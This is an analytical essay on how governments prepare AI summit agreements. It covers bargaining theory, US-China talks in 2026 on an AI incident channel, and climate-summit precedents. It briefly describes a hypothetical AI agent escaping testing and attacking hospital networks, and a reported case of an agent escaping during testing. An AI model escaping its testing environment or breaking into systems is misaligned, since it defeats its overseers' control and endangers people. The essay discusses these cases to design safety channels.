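In a made-up example, countries A and B are discussing two measures. Under the first, each would notify the other of serious AI incidents. A values this at +3, while B values it at -1 because it would have to admit embarrassing failures. Under the second, they would share their methods for testing dangerous models. A values this at -1 because it has the better tests, while B values it at +3. Without a deal, both get 0.

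| What is on offer | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification alone | +3 | -1 | B refuses |
| Shared test methods alone | -1 | +3 | A refuses |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Both together, after A's concession leaks | -1 | +2 | A refuses |

The last row shows the effect of a leak. Suppose a newspaper learns that A has offered to share its test methods but does not know what B has offered in return. The opposition accuses A's government of giving valuable knowledge to a rival, and the controversy does political damage of 3 at home. The package is now worth 3 - 1 - 3 = -1 to A. If withdrawing the offer would end the controversy, A withdraws it. B then loses its gain of 2, although the measures are as useful as before.

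The package is still worth +1 to the two countries combined after a leak, so B might save the deal by adding a concession that gives A more than 1 and takes less than 2 from B. Putnam calls this a side-payment, and argues that negotiators should judge it by how many undecided people it wins over at home, not by its total value to the country receiving it.

Secrecy helps in this example only if people object because they have seen A's concession without A's gain. If they would object just as strongly to the whole package, the package is worth -1 to A whenever it becomes public. Secrecy then only delays the objections until after A has signed, when withdrawing is harder.

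The international deal also gives A an option that its domestic politics could not, because A's parliament cannot vote to make B report its incidents. Putnam calls this "synergistic" linkage. In Bonn, some Americans who opposed higher oil prices might have accepted them in return for more jobs in export industries. Only foreign governments, not Congress, could promise the faster growth abroad that those jobs depended on.

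Packages have drawbacks too. Carraro and Marchiori note that the early writers on linkage also stressed the extra time and effort needed to strike a linked deal. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries that trade with and pollute one another, and examines a rule that any agreement must cover several issues at once. The rule sometimes helps cooperation, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes hinders it. A summit host who insisted on a single AI package could therefore lose a modest agreement on incidents that was ready to sign.

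Someone also needs the authority to trade one issue for another. Putnam warns that if each ministry sets its country's position on the issue it cares about most, other countries will almost certainly reject the resulting package. In the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining rights. On AI, a security agency might refuse to share any test methods while a technology ministry refuses to report any incidents. A sherpa who speaks for the leader is better placed than either to make the trade.

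### Why private talks make it easier to give way

A leader who backs down in public may lose support at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a crisis in which one government threatens another and both have a domestic audience. A public threat is more believable, because the leader who made it would look weak if he dropped it, but giving in to it is also more humiliating for the other leader. A private threat is less believable but easier to yield to, and Kurizaki found that it can work just as well. He illustrates this with an old dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. Governments at an AI summit rarely threaten one another with war, so the model fits them only loosely. Still, a government that drops its objection to foreign safety tests has a similar reason to do so in private.

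Early public positions can trap both sides. In 2005, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar published a model of negotiators who announce demands before talks begin. An announcement gives a negotiator leverage if he would lose support at home by retreating from it. But when both sides would lose similar support, both make demands that no agreement can satisfy together, and each would be better off if neither had made an announcement. In their later model of military crises, *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, war becomes possible once both sides commit themselves publicly. Each side knows exactly what the other wants, so the commitments are the cause, not a misunderstanding. In the example above, A's leader might vow never to give away test methods, and B's leader might vow never to report incidents to a foreign power. Each vow might win applause, but together they rule out a package worth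 2 to each country.

Publicity can also change who takes part in the debate at home. Putnam argues that when an issue becomes politicised, it often attracts groups who worry less about the talks failing, and this shrinks the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home. He thinks this happened to both sides in the Panama Canal talks. President Woodrow Wilson expected publicity to help him in 1919, when he toured the United States to rally the public behind the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected the treaty.

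Negotiators also need to be fairly honest with each other to find a trade. A and B can find their package only if each admits which measure it minds less, and admitting this in public would weaken either country's position at home and abroad. But negotiators can misunderstand each other even in private. Putnam found that those in Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries.

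These arguments favour letting officials negotiate before leaders meet. Katagiri and Min, two political scientists who study private diplomacy, made this point about direct talks between Donald Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un. If talks start near the top, before lower-level officials have worked out the issues confidentially, the talks are less likely to stay private and the leaders are more likely to posture.

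The case for secrecy would be weaker if voters minded compromise less than politicians fear. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) disputes the common assumption that leaders lose respect at home when they compromise in public, and tests how they can compromise without losing it. A government that is confident it can explain a compromise well might therefore negotiate more openly than these models predict.

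### Why the finished promise should be public

Publicity makes bargaining harder, but it can make a finished promise more believable. This idea comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), which models a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. People at home punish a leader who backs down, and this punishment, which Fearon calls "audience costs", grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who continues despite this risk reveals something about how determined he is.

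Fearon's reasoning about threats also applies to promises. Suppose A and B have signed their package. A could accept B's incident reports, worth 3, and secretly withhold its own test methods, avoiding a loss of 1. As long as B does not notice and retaliate, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by keeping its word. If the promise is public and A's government would lose more than 1 at home by breaking it, A does better by keeping its word. So the domestic audience that wrecked the package when half of it leaked can later help hold A to its promise.

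The Bonn summit offers some evidence that a published promise can constrain a leader. Germany and Japan kept their side of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. He could then have kept their concessions and dropped his own, and his closest political aides opposed the policy. Putnam reports that almost nobody on either side of the administration's debate dismissed the pledge as irrelevant. In April 1979, Carter decided to phase out oil price controls by October 1981, later than he had promised. Putnam attributes his compliance to the serious political and diplomatic damage that breaking his word would have done, so foreign governments may have mattered as much as American voters.

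The obvious solution is to bargain in private and publish the result, as the United States and China did with their 2014 climate announcement. The World Trade Organization (WTO) handles disputes in a similar way, starting with private consultations and publishing the panel's ruling if the dispute gets that far. But publication achieves little if nobody can tell when a government has broken its promise. People at home can hardly punish a leader for failing to "take note" of a voluntary initiative. The promise has to be a substantive commitment, and someone has to report later on whether the government kept it. A confidential annex on security matters would weaken the public's ability to hold leaders to their promises, since people could not judge compliance with terms they had never seen.

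Fearon's model suggests that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, because their leaders face stronger domestic audiences. In an agreement between the United States and China, this would make China's promises less credible than America's. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 participants in the United States, casts some doubt on this. Participants expected leaders to face domestic consequences for abandoning a threat, to much the same degree in a dictatorship as in a democracy. But the experiment concerned threats and tested ordinary Americans, so it is weak evidence about whether American officials would trust a Chinese promise on AI.

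### Who loses when the talks are closed

Closed talks make negotiators less accountable. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used a game-theoretic model to compare public and private bargaining. Open talks tempt negotiators to take aggressive positions to prove their loyalty, which makes a breakdown more likely. Negotiators can compromise more easily in closed talks, but the public cannot tell whether they did so to get a better deal or because they never shared its aims.

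Opening the meetings to the public may not fix this. *Negotiating with your mouth full* argues that when formal meetings become public, negotiators have reason to move sensitive discussions to less formal, less visible settings. It tests this with data on informal breaks in Council of the European Union negotiations from 1990 to 2019. If AI summits televised their drafting sessions, officials might well do the real bargaining over lunch, with no minutes kept. A requirement to publish the outcome is harder to evade than one to negotiate in public.

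#### Smaller countries and civil society

Two governments that bargain alone may settle their differences at someone else's expense. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* makes this argument about the WTO's private consultations, and examines trade in individual products to see whether other countries lose out. Agranov and Tergiman, in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, found something similar in a laboratory. When participants had to compete, they used private channels to seek favours from those in power and made back-room deals. They competed less, and the outcomes were more equal, when all communication had to be public.

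The purpose of secrecy may even be to keep other countries uninformed. Brown (2012), in a dissertation on talks about overseas military bases, argues that official secrecy is often aimed mainly at third countries rather than the public at home. If two countries agreed to report AI incidents only to each other, a third country using the same models would not be told about them.

Publishing the agreement would at least show the third country what it was missing, and keeping it open to new signatories would let that country join, but neither would give it a say in the terms. To have a say, it needs to see a draft while the wording can still change, as EU members did before the Paris summit. A summit host could also show smaller countries and some civil society groups a draft at that stage, in confidence. The host would have to choose which groups to include, and those left out could still fairly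 complain.

#### Influence of companies

Secrecy could also give AI companies too much influence. Governments need their technical knowledge and cooperation, so companies are likely to know about negotiations that are hidden from the public. Putnam expects the groups most affected by a deal to have special influence over its ratification. A duty to report incidents would clearly burden a few developers, while its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. If those developers are the only outsiders who know about the talks, only they can object, so secrecy would remove some opposition to a safety agreement but not the opponents with the most to lose.

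Public reporting addresses part of this concern. Once a company's promise is public, outsiders can compare it with what the company does, but they still cannot see whether officials dropped a stronger promise because the company objected. To judge that, they would need to know which companies officials met and what those companies asked for. Governments could probably publish this after a summit without harming the talks, although companies might then be less frank the next time.

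#### Surprise at home

A negotiator who consults too few people may return with a deal that his country rejects. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection" because the negotiator meant to keep his word but could not. In his example, American negotiators agreed during the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change.

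Negotiators can reduce this risk by briefing key people in confidence. After the customs dispute, a 1974 law guaranteed trade agreements a yes-or-no vote in Congress. It also set up private-sector committees so that interest groups could follow the talks and see what their demands would mean. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Schmidt to help show which oil policy could survive American politics. In 1977 an IMF negotiator consulted Italy's unions and left-wing parties directly, then revised his proposal to put more weight on investment and recovery. The Communist Party supported the new version at first, but its support collapsed after an internal split. Committees like those in the 1974 law can also increase company influence unless they include people from outside the industry.

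#### Leaks

The more people officials consult, the more likely a leak becomes. Negotiators can limit the damage by keeping both halves of a trade in the same document, so that a leak does not show one side's concession alone. They can also agree in advance how to explain the package if it comes out early. The Paris draft was published almost unchanged after it leaked, but it contained few concessions to attack.

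Publicity can stop a bad deal before anyone signs it. In the 1980s, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages, but Putnam notes that the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. The United States was urging other countries not to sell arms to Iran at the time, so Americans had good reason to object even to the full terms. But a leak can also destroy a fair deal by revealing only half of it. Negotiators are poorly placed to judge whether their own deal is fair, because they want it to succeed.

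## Have the United States and China settled AI terms before their leaders met?

The United States and China settled AI terms only in outline before their leaders met. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their officials prepared one concrete AI measure, a channel through which each government would warn the other about serious AI incidents. The governments announced it after the Washington meeting. It was still not working three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and by 6 December 2026 neither side appeared to have published the channel's terms.

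These talks are an imperfect test of confidential preparation. Both governments disclosed that officials were meeting, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described much of the American position to reporters. Outsiders can compare his descriptions with what the leaders later announced, but cannot rule out that the two sides privately agreed on more.

### Two years without official talks

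American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, as Ruhl (2024) notes in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would argue the opposite, but the statement still took real diplomatic effort, partly because Chinese officials often suspect that American proposals to reduce risk are meant to hold China back.

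No regular talks followed. In early September, Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held no official talks on AI for more than two years. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and supports such talks.

### Beijing, May 2026

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met near Seoul a few days before Trump flew to Beijing. AI was on the summit's agenda but seems to have had no negotiating team of its own. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang described two preparatory channels, one for diplomacy and one for trade.

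The trade channel produced results. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a White House fact sheet from 17 May, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Neither does Wang's long briefing or the official Chinese account of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

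In answer to a reporter's question on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or names.

The evidence from the American side is spoken remarks. Trump mentioned "guardrails". Bessent said the two countries would start discussions, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups such as terrorists. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh after the summit, collects these statements. The eight weeks ended in July with no report of a meeting. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)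 cited Reuters on a new plan to hold talks before Xi's visit to Washington.

A topic's absence from one government's statement is weak evidence that the two sides didn't discuss it. They had clearly discussed rare earths, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observed that the White House mentioned the subject in May and China's main readout did not. When both governments leave AI out of detailed lists of achievements, it is most likely because officials had nothing ready. The leaders had agreed to talk about AI, but their officials still had to decide which topics to cover.

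### New York and Washington, September 2026

Preparation went further before the second meeting. On Sunday 20 September, four days before the leaders met, Bessent and He talked for hours in New York and agreed to set up an AI dialogue, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Bessent said the United States had also proposed "a notification mechanism between the two countries" for national security incidents, but that was still only a proposal that evening. A working group was due to continue the next day.

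By Friday night the proposal had become an agreement. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant lines. The two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of what Trump now calls super intelligence, or SI, with the next exchange to "occur by November 2026". They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

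The official Chinese account of the leaders' talks, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), describes the dialogue in similar terms. Xi said the two sides could continue it and exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. Both accounts pair "risks and benefits", which suggests that officials had agreed on some wording in advance. Xi also wanted the two countries to prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention an incident channel, but both governments confirmed one on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

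The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the United States had adopted, as quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, and Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it shows how one government's fact sheet can overstate what the other accepted.

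Officials probably did most of the negotiating over the channel. Trump gave reporters conflicting accounts, saying that he and Xi had talked at length about super intelligence and that they had not spent much time on it. Before the summit he had written that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, so he is unlikely to have negotiated a new channel himself. Negotiation by officials would also fit Chinese practice. Chinese diplomats expect extensive negotiation before a summit so that they can secure its results in advance, according to a CNN analysis that appeared in Greek as Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*.

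The September text is more precise than anything from Beijing, but it is not a substantive commitment. It names two governments and a channel they will build. Only the dialogue has a date, and "exchange" is vague enough to include a conversation between the two presidents. The text gives outsiders no way to check whether the channel works. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

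### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a procedure, so the best guide is what researchers have proposed. Elmgren and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The same institute published Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, in September. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes from a test and starts breaking into hospital computers in China. Under a scheme like theirs, events might run as follows:

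1. The company notices the escape and tells the US government.
2. American officials check whether the incident is serious enough to report under the agreed definition.
3. A designated American office sends its Chinese counterpart a short notice on a standard form, covering what happened, when, which systems are at risk and what the company is doing about it.
4. The Chinese office confirms receipt and passes the notice to technical staff, who warn the hospitals.
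5. The two offices exchange questions and updates until the agent is under control.
6. Officials from both countries later review the incident and fix whatever went wrong with the procedure.

The main benefit is that China would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao warns that governments may have little time or information to tell the two apart, and could retaliate by mistake. A notice alone cannot prove that an incident was an accident, because a government that had launched an attack could make the same claim. The notice would be more convincing if it included details the other side could verify, such as the network addresses the agent was using.

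The September announcement left out details that will affect whether anyone uses the channel, including the threshold for using it. Bessent spoke of national security incidents but did not define them. Elmgren and Koh suggest a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They would exclude gradual problems and hostile acts that one government attributes to the other. Xiao mentions a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into a system run by Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers contained it with help from an open Chinese model. That incident would probably fall below Elmgren and Koh's threshold, although the other government might want that kind of early warning. A lower threshold would bring more warnings but also more false alarms. Elmgren and Koh would keep the threshold high and have the two offices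 exchange routine information between emergencies, so that staff know each other and the line stays in working order.

Each government also needs an office to answer the other's calls. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Elmgren and Koh propose the US State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Pairing a diplomatic office with a technical one is meant to address what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities, while only governments can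 make decisions in an international crisis.

Existing hotlines have a poor record. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington line after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh recommend civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. China did this in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A civilian office might also stop answering in a serious enough dispute, when a mistaken accusation would be most dangerous.

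The old lines are also slow. Officials must give 48 hours' notice before a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries. An AI agent could spread across many networks in that time. The new channel would need a much shorter limit, perhaps a few hours for a first notice, and both governments would have to tolerate first notices that are partly wrong.

Finally, a report can give away secrets. To explain how thieves copied a model, a company might have to reveal how it guards its models, and its government might fear that the other side would exploit any weakness. Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to technical facts and exclude intelligence and accusations. Another proposal, *Incident reporting*, recommends that reports be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and that developers from both countries review them together. These protections make it easier for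 a government to join, but a voluntary system also lets it stay silent about the incidents that embarrass it most. Even so, a government that expects its accidents to affect the other country has some reason to report them, because it will want the other side to believe they were accidents.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 29 September, days after the Washington announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to LBC's *Trump signs 'morally-binding' AI agreement with tech leaders amid mounting alarm*. He said doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. This did not strictly rule out the incident channel, since two countries can warn each other about accidents without sharing rules, but it gave American negotiators little room to offer more.

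Bessent nevertheless described a broader plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before the third meeting. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing people Reuters had interviewed, reported that the channel was still not operational on 16 November and that the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

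The leaders met on 19 November, and Trump's team gave several accounts of what they had agreed. Trump told NBC that both men thought it good to set at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The announcement was a sharp change from September, and came after growing technology outages at home had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

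Bessent gave a more specific account, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length and shows that his wording changed during the interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These are very different promises. Under the last one, a commander could approve an operation and then leave AI to choose every target.

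The Chinese account is more general. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The summary does not mention military decisions, testing methods or the incident channel. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reported that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. That plan might eventually include AI terms.

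On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration on nuclear weapons. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The governments were evidently able to publish a text that week when they had agreed on one. It helped that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the key sentence in 1985. AI negotiators have almost no accepted wording to reuse beyond the 2024 statement.

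| Meeting | What officials had prepared | American account | Chinese account | What existed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | AI on the agenda; no known draft | "Guardrails" and a "protocol" in spoken remarks; no AI in the fact sheet | No AI in the readout; a spokesperson confirmed a dialogue on 19 May | No reported official AI talks until September |
| Washington, September | A dialogue agreed and an incident channel proposed on 20 September | A dialogue, with an exchange by November, and an incident channel | The dialogue in the readout; the channel confirmed on 26 September | A channel still not operational on 16 November |
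| Shenzhen, November | Testing methods, human judgment and the channel, as Bessent described them on 10 November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Closer communication on AI safety; AI under human control | No known joint AI text by 6 December |

Across the three meetings, the measures that came from officials were more precise than those from Trump. There were at least two days of talks about the channel before anyone announced it. The leaders had not defined the limits of the guardrails, which therefore look more like an instruction to start negotiating than settled terms. A fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December.

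### What stayed off the table

The United States kept its limits on chip exports out of the AI talks. Greer said in New York that export controls were not on the agenda, and after the Washington summit he called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology". The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is still the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier.

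Leaving chips out made the talks easier to start because the two countries did not have to reopen their most bitter technology dispute. It also meant that Washington could not offer a concession China would probably value highly. An incident channel doesn't require such a concession, since both countries gain from it directly. But if Washington wants something China is less willing to give, such as access to Chinese test results, it may have to offer something in return, and it has so far ruled out chips, the most obvious option.

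Xi met Trump and spoke of cooperation on AI safety despite new US restrictions. In September, Xiao had advised both governments against imposing any just before a dialogue. On 15 November, the State Department announced a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. Asked about it, a Chinese spokesperson criticised "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. On 16 November, three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi might have agreed to firmer terms without the new rules, but no public evidence shows this.

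Slowing AI development was not seriously under discussion either. Some American technology leaders had called for a slowdown on safety grounds, but both presidents resisted, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering".

### What unofficial dialogues contributed

Experts from both countries kept meeting while their governments were not talking. Such meetings are called Track 2 talks because the participants do not formally represent their governments. In January 2025, for example, American and Chinese specialists discussed AI and security at a public Brookings event, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The International Dialogues on AI Safety also bring together experts from different countries.

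The best-documented case from 2026 is a trip that three Americans made to Shanghai and Beijing in late April, about two weeks before Trump's visit. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their trip in *Ahead of Beijing*. They spoke at two conferences about loss of control, the danger that AI systems become too capable and independent for people to oversee or correct. They also met privately with researchers, company representatives and officials, and came home convinced that a structured dialogue was possible. Two of them had served in the White House and the Pentagon, so they knew what officials could use. But this is their own account, and it doesn't name any decision that the meetings changed.

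The timing allows for some influence by unofficial groups. Elmgren went on the April trip, then co-wrote both IAPS proposals for an incident channel. The United States formally proposed such a channel in September, the same month the second IAPS proposal appeared. But Ruhl had already called for a US-China hotline for AI incidents in June 2024, drawing on the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. China also had domestic reasons to be interested, since its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Neither Bessent nor He appears to have publicly credited an unofficial group.

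Unofficial groups can also reach conclusions that one of the governments will not accept. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a project from Beijing and Cambridge, with contributors from universities and companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Their paper, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), recommended a global system centred on the United Nations. Three months later, the White House's representative in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI altogether.

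Xiao, who knows these dialogues from the Chinese side, thinks the main obstacles are political. She argues that experts already discuss many of the technical questions, but American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet directly. Some may also worry that taking part will make it harder to travel later. She suggests meeting online or in neutral countries, and would start with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies before anything more elaborate.

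Unofficial researchers have made their clearest contribution so far by supplying nearly all the public detail on how an incident channel might operate, including the definition of an incident, the choice of agencies and the limits on what a notice should contain. Officials could use that work to fill in the details of the September agreement if their leaders tell them to.

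## What do climate, nuclear and financial summits show about preparation?

The AI summits are too recent for anyone to know how well their agreements will last. Summits on climate change, nuclear material and the financial crisis of 2008 have longer records, and governments prepared for them in very different ways. The five cases below are useful for comparing these approaches but are not a representative sample of summits.

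| Meeting | Settled beforehand | By whom | How secretly | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen climate conference, 2009 | No agreed text; a Danish compromise draft | The Danish prime minister's office, consulting selected governments | Draft secret until a newspaper published it | Leaders wrote a short accord, which the conference did not adopt |
| Paris climate conference, 2015 | National targets; an understanding between the United States and China | Each government; American and Chinese negotiators | US-China talks secret for nine months; targets public | All parties adopted an agreement |
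| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | A communiqué and separate national pledges | Sherpas; each government for its own pledges | Drafts private; many pledges public | Governments completed about 80% of the first pledges within two years |
| London G20, 2009 | Plans for financial rules and much of the money | Working groups and finance ministries | Drafts private; some contributions already public | A $1.1 trillion announcement, mostly not new |
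| US-North Korea summit, Hanoi, 2019 | No agreement on the main trade | Envoys with limited authority | Talks public; terms private | The leaders left without a deal |

### Copenhagen, 2009

The United Nations conference in Copenhagen was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that obliged rich countries, but not poor ones, to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Denmark, the host, had spent three years preparing. *The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup, 2010) draws on interviews inside the Danish government to describe two camps that pursued different strategies.

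The climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, worked through the UN negotiations and held informal meetings where 20 to 30 ministers could talk without formal instructions. The prime minister's office had little faith in the UN process and, from the summer of 2009, wrote its own compromise, which Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen tested privately on other leaders and kept revising. This preparation was confidential, but it had leaders discussing a different text from the one in the UN negotiations. A senior Danish official told Meilstrup that the gap between the two was too big.

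Shortly before the conference, Denmark invited 20 to 30 governments to discuss the compromise together. The United States, Russia and China refused to come unless they received the text first. The prime minister's office sent it, although Hedegaard had warned that copies in circulation would help anyone who wanted to spoil the talks. On the second day of the conference, the Guardian published a leaked copy.

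The leaked draft was out of date and omitted the half of the Danish proposal that dealt with the Kyoto Protocol, so Denmark appeared to be abandoning a treaty that developing countries badly wanted to keep. Sudan's delegate, who spoke for the developing countries, denounced the text as undemocratic and unfair, even though Sudan had seen it before the conference. In *Tempers Rise Over Danish Text at Climate Summit*, Miller (2009) quoted former US vice-president Al Gore as saying that people should not put too much emphasis on a leak so early in the talks. Yvo de Boer, the head of the UN climate secretariat, later told his staff that the Danish text had "destroyed two years of effort in one fell swoop". His office had warned against the Danish strategy and the talks had been going badly for a year, so he may have blamed the text too much.

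Negotiators were due to give ministers an almost finished text after the first week. Instead, ministers received long drafts that left open the size of emissions cuts, the money for poor countries and the future of the Kyoto Protocol. Rasmussen took over the chair in the second week to present his compromise, but delegations, including allies such as Britain and Australia, insisted that he withhold it.

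More than a hundred leaders were by then arriving, but there was no deal for them to approve. A small group of them and their sherpas worked through the last night on a new three-page document, and on Friday morning 26 leaders began drafting it themselves. The United States wanted international checks on China's emissions, which China regarded as a threat to its sovereignty. China and others wanted deeper American cuts, but the United States would not agree to cut its emissions by more than 17% from their 2005 level by 2020. That evening President Barack Obama walked uninvited into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa and reached a deal with them. The deal set no target for global emissions in 2050 and did not even include figures for the rich countries' own cuts.

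The full conference, which works by consensus, still had to adopt the result. Tørstad (2026), in *How France Delivered COP21*, notes that the other delegations had only an hour to consider it. Several refused to accept a text that others had negotiated in secret. After more than seven hours, the conference "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord instead of adopting it, a phrase that recurs in the New Delhi declaration on AI.

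The accord still had some effect. Within months, 122 countries responsible for about 90% of global emissions had associated themselves with it. Rich countries promised $30 billion in climate aid for 2010–2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020. But according to a study Meilstrup cites, the national targets would lead to about 3°C of warming, and doi.dk's *New research* (2024) reported that most of the countries at Copenhagen had missed the goals they set in 2009.

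### Paris, 2015

Before Paris, governments took the most difficult numbers out of the joint negotiation by letting each country decide its own contribution to cutting emissions and file it with the UN. Forest Trends' *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal* traces the idea to a deadlock at earlier talks in Warsaw, where the United States, Japan and other rich countries would not commit to cuts until large developing economies did too.

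The United States and China then announced their targets together in Beijing in November 2014. Their negotiators had been working in secret since February, when the American climate envoy, Todd Stern, called his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. Secretary of State John Kerry raised the idea with Chinese leaders a few days later. The White House adviser John Podesta recalled in the South China Morning Post's *How a deal was sealed* that they found it interesting but "were not eager to pursue it". In March, Obama wrote privately to Xi Jinping.

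Even this unusually careful preparation ran late. Podesta and Stern were still negotiating China's targets the day before Obama left for Beijing, according to Friends of the Earth's *The climate deal that almost wasnt* (2014). The approaching meeting probably helped both sides finish, since neither would have wanted to lose the summit's main announcement.

The resulting targets, listed in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014), were for the United States to cut its net emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and for China's carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. China would also get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. "Around" gave China some leeway on when its emissions would peak, but each promise specified a country, a quantity and a date. In the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the two presidents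 also promised to work for an outcome "with legal force" in Paris.

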